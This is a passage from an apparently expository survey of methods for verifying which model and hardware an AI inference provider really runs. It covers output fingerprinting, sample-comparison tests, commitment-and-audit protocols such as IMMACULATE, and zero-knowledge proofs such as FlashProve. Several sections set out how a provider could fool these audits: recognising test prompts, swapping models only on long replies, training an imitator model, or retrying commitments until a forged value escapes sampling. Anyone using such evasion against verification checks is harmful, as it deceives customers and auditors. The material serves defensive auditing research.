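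All the experiments used NVIDIA chips, though other researchers have mapped the corresponding circuits in some AMD chips. On the H100, cuBLAS sometimes uses a closed family of kernels for sequences shorter than about 250 tokens. Because of this, the emulator got 37.9% of the numbers wrong at one stage in a test with 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of cuBLAS also covers the H100 and might help to emulate these kernels.

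Cankaya's work does not cover training. Training includes a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, and common kernels for that pass still use atomic additions. *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that avoid them by giving each unit of the GPU a separate place to collect its sums, then combining those sums in a fixed order.

In the comments on Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026), a draft design for monitoring data centres, one reader objected that a single unpredictable software component would break exact replay, and that any update could too. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already the norm for inference. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before and the verifier can't check a few random steps with little computation.

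The draft also acknowledges that a failed check does not reveal its cause. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the verifier's software may have bugs. A tiny discrepancy suggests an innocent cause when the method is approximate. But a hash mismatch looks the same whether one bit flipped or a different model ran, so the verifier would need the underlying activations to find out what went wrong.

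## Identifying the serving system from its answers alone

Most customers get no fingerprints, seeds or logs from a provider. They can still send prompts and read the replies, which carry traces of the model and the system that runs it.

In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) try to identify a server's inference engine (the program that batches requests and manages memory, such as vLLM or SGLang), its attention backend (the set of attention kernels that the engine calls) and its type of GPU. They assume that the tester already knows the model and its system prompt. They present the method mainly as an attack, because an intruder who knows that a server runs vLLM can try vLLM's known security holes. But a customer who has paid for H100s could also use it to check that they are getting them.

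### Prompts that sit near a tie

Rounding differences change a reply only at near-ties, so Wimbauer and colleagues chose prompts likely to produce them. One prompt was "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?", which they put to the same Qwen model on three systems:

| Engine, attention backend and GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, FlashAttention, A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
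| SGLang, FlashInfer, H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM, FlashInfer, H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

At temperature zero, the first system answers "No" and the third answers "Yes". Rounding errors could explain the differences in probability, even though they look large. The "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is −0.5, 0 and +0.25 in the three systems. Between 16 and 32, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if the logits were in that range, the gaps in the first and third systems differed by only six rounding steps.

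One answer reveals little, because many systems share it. In principle, five yes-or-no questions could give 30 systems different patterns of answers, since 2⁵ = 32, but real questions rarely split the systems so evenly. Wimbauer and colleagues started with nearly 7,000 prompts, in four groups aimed at different stages of the computation:

- 5,000 yes-or-no questions need only one token in reply, so any difference arises in prefill.
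- 1,700 passages contain a rare string of characters that the model has to repeat, which tests decode.
- 150 long texts with a number hidden in them make the engine split prefill into pieces.
- 100 requests to repeat a sentence or word 100 times make the engine reuse stored results.

The researchers turned each system's replies into a list of numbers. A yes-or-no question scores 1 for "yes" and 0 otherwise, a retrieval task scores 1 if the reply contains the right string, and a repetition task scores the fraction of repeats completed. They then trained three random forests, one each to identify the engine, the backend and the GPU. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the list, such as whether the system answered "yes" to a certain prompt.

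### Thirty systems, and what blurs the signal

The tests covered four engines, six attention backends and three GPUs (H100, A100 and L4), which gave 30 workable combinations. Each ran three small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. At temperature zero, the forests identified every component correctly, and for one model 113 prompts were enough. This was an easy test, because without random sampling a system keeps giving the same answers, and the forest only has to match them to a pattern from its training data.

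Random sampling makes the task much harder. These are the average accuracies across the three models:

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperatures above zero, the tester sent each prompt 50 times, so even 113 prompts would take 5,650 queries, although accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20 repeats. The tester also has to know the server's temperature. When the forests were trained at one temperature and the server used another, accuracy in identifying the GPU fell to 34–42%, barely better than guessing.

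Batch size matters too. Forests trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 still identified the engine in 90–99% of cases at a batch size of 256, but they identified the GPU in 68–97% of cases, depending on the model. Each of these tests kept the batch size constant, whereas on a busy commercial server it changes from moment to moment.

The forests can only identify components they were trained on, so a server with an unfamiliar GPU will still get one of the three GPU labels used in training. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work at all on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A provider can also limit the number of prompts per customer, though a tester could get around this with several accounts.

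An earlier method needed the log-probabilities that some services return with each token, rather than text alone. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the bit patterns of these log-probabilities. With 256 requests to a known model, it distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention kernel with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It did poorly on language models not in its training data, and it could not distinguish the RTX 8000 GPU from the RTX 2080 Ti, because their calculations gave identical results.

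### Comparing samples of text

To check which model is running, a tester needs a signal that is still detectable when the GPU changes. Testers usually collect many replies from both the suspect service and a trusted one, then test whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared two sets of replies, one from each source, character by character or token by token. If the sources are the same, two replies to a prompt should match in about as many places whether they come from the same set or different sets. With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

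*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the suspect service. The tester generates 100 replies to the same prompt on a local copy of the model, scores all 101 by how likely their tokens are, and records the suspect reply's rank. Over many prompts, these ranks should be spread evenly if the service is running the right model. The test works only for models with public weights, because the tester needs a local copy. It often caught 4-bit versions, but it flagged 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it is designed to flag an honest service.

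### One-word answers as a fingerprint

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much shorter replies. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. The most common answer was 47 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 from Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o mostly returned 42, 37 or 57.

The tester first collects reference answers from a deployment of the model they trust, such as the developer's own service. Bruckner used ten tasks, including picking a random letter, naming a favourite colour and flipping a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This made 40 questions, and most models answered each one 30 times at temperature 1. The tester later asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and measures how much the two sets of answers differ.

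The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, with M the average of the two, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),  where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose that the trusted service answers 42 half of the time and 37 the other half, while the suspect endpoint always answers 42. Their average has 42 with probability 0.75 and 37 with probability 0.25. The entropies are 1 bit for the trusted service, 0 for the suspect and 0.811 for the average, so

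JSD = 0.811 − ½(1) − ½(0) = 0.311

The tester averages the divergences over all the questions and accepts the endpoint if the result is below a threshold. Even an endpoint running the claimed model won't score zero, because small samples differ by chance. Bruckner found a typical distance of 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, and 0.463 between different models. An average of 0.311 would be hard to interpret because it lies about midway between the two.

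The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest endpoints and accepts impostors at the same rate. Bruckner ran 165 honest comparisons and 27,060 comparisons between different models, and found an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 questions, 10.6% with 8, and 23.3% with one. A check with 16 questions takes 240 queries and costs at most a few cents.

A test with a 7.3% error rate is too unreliable to support an accusation by itself. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were running a swapped model, the test would flag about 46 of them, but also about 69 of the 950 with no swap. It is more useful as a low-effort way to decide which endpoints to investigate further.

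### The same model at different hosts

The honest comparisons were also easier than a real check, because both halves of the answers came from the same period and the same mix of hosts. For a harder test, Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model. The typical distance rose to 0.227, and the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In ten of the pairs, the hosts were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Different models are typically 0.463 apart, so Bruckner overstates this result in describing it as more than two distinct models typically differ. One pair did exceed that distance, with Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B 0.716 apart.

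Nobody outside these companies knows whether any of them had swapped a model. The ten pairs could be correct detections or false alarms, so the AUC of 0.880 may understate how well the method works. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also asked models for random numbers and strings in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, and could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts for the same open model. They attribute the differences to quantization and kernels, not to substitution.

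An honest service can also fail because of its settings. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a successor to Bruckner's test that replaces the distance threshold with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both services answered alike. The test uses five questions with 50 answers each, and in trials with four current models it reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. When they kept the same model and changed only its settings, a request for answers in a particular style or format made DeepSeek's model fail the test at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt.

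A pass is therefore evidence only that the endpoint's answers to these questions were statistically similar to the trusted service's while the test was running. It doesn't show which model produced any particular past answer. If a customer received a poor translation in March, a test in April can't identify the model that wrote it, and neither can the translation alone, because many models could have produced it. Token-DiFR can examine past output, but only with a record of the seed. Black-box tests also give no evidence about undeclared computation.

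### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider could detect test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner replies that the tester can reword the questions endlessly and mix them with ordinary traffic, but did not test whether rewording changes the answers. If it does, the tester has to enrol the model again for each new wording.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, instead generate new questions for each model, about obscure numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge. The model gives the same answer to these every time, right or wrong, but other models often give a different one. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, this method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and flagged none of the honest services. Fang and colleagues say it would fail against a provider that recognised every test question.

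The provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's answers. Bruckner argues that imitating them on arbitrary everyday questions would amount to running the expensive model. His argument seems too optimistic, because the cheap model only has to match a few short answers and can be much worse at everything else. Zhang, Zhang and Qin mention the GhostPrint attack, which fine-tunes a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

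### Close relatives and part-time substitutes

Models from the same family are natural substitutes for one another, but they often give similar answers, which makes these swaps harder to detect. Gao and colleagues detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some members of the Llama family. Miao and colleagues distinguished all 16 of their models, including related ones, but did not test compressed copies of the same model. Bruckner's test excludes models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers come from a different process.

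Providers can make detection harder by swapping the model on only some requests, which *API-TAIL* calls the economically relevant case. For a typical pair of clearly different models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin needed about 8 queries to detect a substitute that handled 40% of requests, and 64 to detect one that handled 5%. The number of queries grows faster for models that are hard to tell apart, roughly quadrupling when the substitute's share is halved. They also simulated a service that sent 30% of requests to a substitute, and detected it 85% of the time with 80 queries. That result leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too similar or not distinctive enough.

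These figures apply if the provider picks the requests to swap at random, but it could choose them by length instead. Bruckner's queries limit the reply to 16 tokens, and the provider can see this limit. It could send all such requests to the genuine model at almost no cost and save money by swapping the model on longer ones. Rewording the questions would not hide the limit. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real chats, which are harder to recognise, but they also cut the replies off at 30 tokens. A tester could avoid this problem by asking for replies of ordinary length, but would have to pay for the extra tokens.

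## IMMACULATE: committing to every answer and proving a few

Black-box tests can't show which model wrote a particular past answer, and replay requires the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is meant to solve both problems. The provider sends a short commitment with every reply and later has to prove that a few of those replies came from the model it advertised, without revealing the weights.

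### From commitment to proof

The protocol has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's full-precision weights.
2. For each request, it draws a random seed and generates the reply as usual. It saves the logits behind every discrete choice, which means each token and, in a mixture-of-experts model, each selection of experts.
3. It hashes the seed and logits together and sends the hash with the reply and the number of tokens it is charging for.
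4. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer. After receiving a reply, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
5. The provider reruns the request on the full-precision model and proves that it carried out the rerun correctly.

The last step uses verifiable computation, a set of methods for showing that a program ran correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Here the secret inputs are the weights, the seed and the saved logits. The program checks that these inputs match the two hashes, that the seed and logits produce the tokens in the reply, and that the token count is right. It then reports how far the saved logits were from those of the rerun.

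With TOPLOC, a provider could run a cheaper model's text through the genuine model and get a valid fingerprint. This fails under IMMACULATE because the genuine logits and the committed seed would select different tokens, so a passed audit supports the claim that the genuine model generated the text. But the provider draws the seed itself, so it could try several and keep the reply it likes best. Letting the customer choose the seed, as Token-DiFR allows, would prevent this. Guo and colleagues assume the provider cheats only for money, so they leave out attacks like this one that raise its costs.

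### Measuring the distance from the reference

The rerun uses 32-bit arithmetic and the provider's server normally uses 16-bit, so even honest logits differ slightly. The rerun follows the provider's choice of tokens and experts, which stops a small difference from leading to a different reply. At each choice, the program can convert both sets of logits to probabilities p and q and compute their total variation distance:

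TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the reference gives "blue" 45% and "grey" 55%. If the provider's logits give 52% and 48%, the distance is ½(0.07 + 0.07) = 0.07. A cheaper model that gave 80% and 20% would be 0.35 away.

Guo and colleagues call the spread of these distances the logit distance distribution. Ordinary rounding rarely produces large distances, 8-bit arithmetic produces more of them, and a different model produces many. The auditor flags a reply if too large a share of its distances exceeds a threshold.

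The tests used questions from three public collections, one of math problems and two of factual questions. The last column gives the range across the three.

| Claimed model | What the server ran | Distances above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | the same model, 16-bit | 0.017% | none |
| Llama 3 70B | the same model, 8-bit | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
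| Qwen3-32B | the same model, 16-bit | 0.17% | none |
| Qwen3-32B | the same model, 8-bit | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | the same model, 16-bit | 0.074% | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | the same model, 8-bit | 5.5% | 2.0–5.0% |

Few 8-bit replies were flagged because Guo and colleagues chose the limits to avoid false alarms, aiming to catch only about 5% of them. They estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest replies would fail. That rate is too low to measure directly with a few thousand requests, so they extrapolated from the most extreme honest replies.

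The audit also covers overcharging. Some companies bill for a model's reasoning but hide it, so the customer can't count the tokens. A provider that bills for 3,000 tokens after generating 1,000 would have to commit to logits for 2,000 invented steps, and the reference model would not reproduce them. Guo and colleagues argue that this amounts to using a different model, which their test detects, but they did not run an experiment on overcharging.

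### Why a few thousand audits can be enough

The arithmetic is similar to that of Cankaya's random checks, except that auditing a dishonest reply detects the cheating only some of the time. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and audits detect 1% of those cases, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. Over 3,000 audits, the chance of catching it at least once is 95%.

To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would tolerate three flagged replies a day. An honest provider would have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding that limit. The cheating provider would exceed it on about 35% of days, so its chance of staying within the limit every day for a month is roughly 1 in 500,000.

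If the same provider cheated on 1% of requests instead of 10%, it would exceed the limit about once in ten years. The type of cheating also matters. A provider that replaced Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B for 1% of requests could expect at least 12 flags a day.

Saving and hashing the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1%, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. Proving 3,000 audited replies therefore takes as much machine time as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary ones. That is under 0.3% of a day's work for a service with a billion requests a day, but 12% to 27% for one with 10 million. The share of the service's costs would be smaller, because the proofs run on CPUs, which are cheaper than GPUs.

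These timings come from a prototype that reruns the request in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which code it ran, instead of producing a cryptographic proof. The paper advertises auditing "without trusted hardware", but an auditor who relies on the prototype has to trust the processor's manufacturer. A purely cryptographic proof would remove that dependence but require much more computation.

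### Opening a few values instead of proving everything

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) avoid proving the whole computation. The provider commits to its execution trace, the list of all the activations behind a reply, and shows the verifier only a few of those activations.

The commitment is a Merkle tree. The provider hashes the values, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To open one of 1,024 values, it sends the value and ten other hashes, one from each level. The verifier recomputes the root from these, so the provider can't substitute another value.

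The verifier picks a number at random from the output layer. The provider opens that number, the activations that feed into it, and the connecting weights, which it has committed to separately. Suppose two activations, 2 and 3, feed in with weights 0.5 and −0.2. The result should be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the provider used a model whose weights were 0.6 and 0.1, its trace will contain 1.5 and fail the check. If the check passes, the verifier picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check one layer down, until the path reaches the prompt.

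Checking isolated activations worked less well than checking a complete path, because related models barely differ in their early layers. A complete path always includes the later layers, where they differ more.

The method relies on trace separation, the assumption that if two models' outputs differ enough, their activations also differ in many places, so a random path is likely to include a discrepancy. No theorem guarantees this, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to distinguish dogs from cats and the other to distinguish dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 photos of dogs, both were right at least 95% of the time, but over 176,100 random paths, the average difference between their activations never fell below 0.070. They also compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The average difference rose from 0.013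 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

They then tried to forge traces by adjusting Llama's activations until the model produced a chosen output. In about 3.5 million path measurements, the forged activations were never closer than 0.373 to the genuine ones. A second attack, which swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens, came as close as 0.031.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a forged trace doesn't have to resemble the genuine one. The verifier only checks whether each opened activation follows from those below it. A forger can alter one activation and compute everything above it correctly, leaving a single faulty step. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that in a layer of N numbers, one random path has at most a 1/N chance of including that step, so at most 1 in 4,096 for a layer of 4,096 numbers. They leave protection against arbitrary forgeries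 in language models as an open problem. They also did not test quantized models, which are among the most tempting substitutes.

IMMACULATE is faster than zkLLM, a system that proves the complete computation. Committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same machine. Verification took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. But the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB, and it contained some of the model's weights, so a company with a secret model would reveal a little of it in each audit.

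In April, the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (2026) in Buenos Aires announced *CommitLLM*, a related protocol from LambdaClass for models with public weights. To check large matrix multiplications quickly, the verifier picks a secret random vector v before the audit and computes u = vᵀW for a weight matrix W. If the provider claims that Wx = y, the verifier checks whether vᵀy = ux. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million, and a provider that doesn't know v is very unlikely to pass with a wrong answer. The check is exact because the prototype works with 8-bit integers, but attention runs in floating point and is checked only approximately. Recording the trace slows generation by 12–14%, and computing the commitment takes additional time, which LambdaClass measures separately. On a CPU, checking one token from Llama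 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds for an audit of ten layers and about 10 milliseconds for a full audit.

### How large a penalty has to be

Anchuri and colleagues accept a low chance of detection because a provider that faces a heavy penalty may not take the risk. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, put a number on this. Let g be the gain from cheating on one reply, a the chance of an audit, p the chance that the audit detects the cheating, and F the penalty. Cheating loses money on average only if

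a · p · F > g

Their own protocol, which their company plans to deploy, splits the computation into chunks and proves a random selection. In a run of Llama-2-70B, it proved 3 of 161 chunks, plus the two that contain the prompt and the answer. A single false chunk among the 161 would go undetected 98% of the time. To deter this, the penalty has to be at least 54 times the gain if the verifier audits every reply, and 537 times if it audits one in ten.

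The same formula applies to *IMMACULATE*. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day, the auditor checks 3,000 of them, and 8-bit arithmetic saves a tenth of a cent per reply. With a detection rate of 1.3%, the penalty would have to be about $26,000 per flagged reply. A large company could pay that, but a fine for every flag could also punish an honest company as often as once a month, at the highest error rate Guo and colleagues consider.

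### Two competing servers

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two servers that answer the same request. If the answers differ, a referee with little computing power can identify the wrong one, as long as at least one server is honest. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation.

Both servers commit to their activations in an agreed order, storing each one with a hash of all those before it. The referee compares the two servers' middle entries. If they match, the first disagreement must come later. If they don't, it is at that entry or earlier. Each round halves the part left to search, so 20 rounds are enough for a trace of a million activations. The referee then computes the first disputed activation from inputs that both servers accept.

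*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to training. The referee first finds the training step where two servers diverged, then the single operation within it. Honest servers' results have to match to the last bit, because a rounding difference would look like fraud. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on different GPUs, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower on an A100. The customer has to pay two servers, and if both are dishonest, the referee may accept a wrong answer.

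### Why the commitment has to come first

If a provider computes a fingerprint only when someone asks for it, it can run the genuine model on that one request and produce a perfect record. A commitment sent with the reply prevents this. TOPLOC's fingerprints can also be sent with the reply, but they fix only 128 numbers per block. A single hash can fix the entire trace, and the provider doesn't know which part the verifier will ask to see. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) also requires the commitment before the audit, to stop a provider from switching to another computation when audited.

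The verifier's random choices must also come after the commitment. Some protocols derive these choices from the commitment to save a round of messages. A provider can then invent a value, compute the commitment, see which parts the verifier would check, and try again if the invention would be caught. Lim and Yong carried out this attack on GPT-2. Even when the protocol checked 10 of 25 chunks, they needed only three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. Preventing the attack requires someone other than the provider to supply the random choices after the provider has registered exactly one commitment for the request. A refusal to open the record must count against the provider, or it could refuse whenever the check would expose an invented value.

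### Selected replies and unknown models

Random audits are poor at catching rare, targeted cheating. The auditor in *IMMACULATE* tests replies to the auditor's own prompts, so a provider that cheats only on very long documents, or only on one customer, may never cheat on the auditor. The provider may also recognise the auditor's prompts, as with black-box tests.

Every reply carries a commitment, so a customer could in principle demand a proof for one that looks suspicious, provided the saved logits still exist. But the limits used in the tests let through about 90% or more of 8-bit replies, so a pass would be weak evidence about any single reply. The protocol is much better suited to checking a provider's overall conduct.

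The other gap is in the identity claim, because a published hash fixes a set of weights without showing outsiders which weights they are. The commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong), so a provider could commit to a cheap model from the start, sell it under a better model's name and pass every audit.

IMMACULATE's experiments show that even a faithful conversion can change the model. To make the computation provable, IMMACULATE converted a small Llama-style model to integer arithmetic. The converted model's top-ranked token matched the original's at only 85% of positions, so safety tests of the original would not automatically apply to it. An evaluator could tie the tests to the commitment by demanding proofs for the test replies and publishing the hash those proofs refer to. Customers could then check that later proofs refer to the same hash.

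## FlashProve: a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a reply

IMMACULATE's prototype relied on trusted hardware because cryptographic proofs took too much computation. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces a purely cryptographic proof for a model with 400 billion parameters. A customer can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. If no trusted party can replay the reply, this proof is the strongest available evidence of which model produced it. By default, however, each proof covers only one token.

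Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists contributors from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds similar proofs for blockchains. The first listed contributor, Roy Rinberg, also worked on the defence against weight theft. Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

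### What a zkSNARK is

FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". A zkSNARK shows that a program gave a certain output, even if some of the program's inputs are secret. Here the program is the model's forward pass and the secret inputs are the weights. "Succinct" means the proof is small and quick to check compared with the computation. "Non-interactive" means the provider sends a single message, which anyone can check later. "Argument of knowledge" means the provider must have weights that match the commitment.

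A good proof system has three properties:

- Completeness: an honest provider's proof passes the check.
- Soundness: a provider has no realistic chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Zero knowledge protects the provider by keeping the weights secret, while soundness protects the customer. To establish zero knowledge, cryptographers describe a simulator that produces data that looks just like a real proof without using the weights. A real proof therefore can't give the weights away. A cheating provider can't use the simulator to forge a proof, because the simulator works only by controlling the random choices in the check, which a real provider can't do.

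A forward pass consists largely of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can verify a long sum without adding it up again. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, a Chinese news report, FlashProve runs sumcheck about 2,000 times per inference. Suppose that

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

and the provider claims that the values of g add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The check goes as follows:

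1. The provider adds up the two cases for y and sends what is left, 5x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, where 5x + 3 is 23. The provider sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, where 7y + 8 is 43. The verifier then computes g(4, 5) directly and also gets 43.

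If the provider had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at the random x. The provider then has to send another false line to match that value, and the direct calculation at the end reveals the false claim. The verifier computes g only once, however long the sum is. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the check takes only 30 rounds.

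In a real proof, the last step needs a value computed from the weights. The provider supplies this value with a proof that it agrees with the commitment. The provider also derives the "random" choices from a hash of everything it has sent so far. Lim and Yong attacked this shortcut by making repeated attempts, which is infeasible here because each attempt is so unlikely to succeed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round for a similar system.

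### The four steps and what they cost

FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, using a public 4-bit version of its weights. Most of the figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once.
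2. The provider serves the reply.
3. Afterwards, the provider runs the prompt and reply through an integer version of the model and produces a proof of 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length.
4. The customer checks the proof on a CPU. This takes about 17 seconds with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one.

The third step uses integers because cryptographic proofs need exact arithmetic. The integers 256, 1 and 1 add up to 258 in any order, so the rounding problem disappears. For functions such as the exponential, the integer model looks up the result in a table, and the proof shows that every result came from the right row.

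*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 proves 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. A batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, or about nine seconds of GPU time per request. This speed is possible partly because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and partly because the provider already has the complete text and can process its tokens together, as in prefill. The weights take up 232 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU, so the software keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU a few layers at a time. Batching spreads the time these transfers take over many requests.

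Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time overall as ordinary serving in vLLM on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Few companies would spend that much GPU time on every reply, but a provider could prove a random sample, as in IMMACULATE. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to its GPU time.

According to Solberg, one commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. There is a limit because each proof opens a few values from the encoded weights, and the random numbers that hide the rest can protect only a limited number of openings. A service with a billion requests a day would use up a commitment in 24 minutes if it proved every reply, and in about 16 days if it proved one in a thousand.

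### How far the field has come since 2024

Two years earlier, the leading system, zkLLM, could prove one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. In 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* converted a DeepSeek model into a provable form. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites another preprint, whose system needed 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a single processor core. The table compares zkLLM with the two systems from November 2026. The proof size and checking time listed for zkLLM come from Anchuri and colleagues' test on a 7-billion-parameter model.

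| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | up to 13 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion |
| Proving time | under 15 minutes per inference | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 KB | 18.78 MB | 141 MB |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |

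Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, and that FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on ordinary dense models, counting only the parameters in use. Some of this improvement comes from newer GPUs. FlashProve's proofs are about 100 times as large as zkLLM's, and Sable's about 770 times as large. FlashProve's proofs rely on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers. zkLLM used elliptic-curve cryptography, which gives shorter proofs but would not withstand quantum computers.

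Other companies are working on such proofs. In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. According to noze, Attestable's system handled up to 16,000 tokens and also converted matrix multiplications to integers. Its benchmarks were early results on a single H100.

### What exactly the proof covers

In FlashProve's default setting, Solberg explains, the provider proves that the committed model ranks one particular token highest as the continuation of a given text. This is narrower than showing that a model produced "each response", which is how Anthropic describes the use of proofs of inference. The given text is only an input, so the proof doesn't show who wrote it. Covering a 200-token reply this way would take 200 proofs, or about half an hour of GPU time at nine seconds each. The figure of 110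 tokens per second therefore counts the tokens the model processes, most of which the default setting doesn't check.

An optional FlashProve setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but it doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. This is more practical but weaker, because more than one reply can pass. A dishonest provider could use that freedom to steer the reply or hide data in it, as it could with near-ties in Token-DiFR.

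Neither setting checks random sampling. If the temperature is above zero, the customer can't tell from the proof whether the provider drew the tokens fairly or picked the ones it preferred. A provider could also cut a reply short, and the remaining text would pass as complete. Sable covers both problems by including in its proofs the stopping rule and a seed that depends on a number from the customer.

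FlashProve therefore fully supports the generation claim only when decoding is greedy and every token has a proof. Only one reply can pass in that case, so who typed it first makes no difference to the customer. With the optional setting, the evidence supports something closer to a consistency claim, though it is far more exact about the model's arithmetic than an activation fingerprint.

### The integer model and the one customers use

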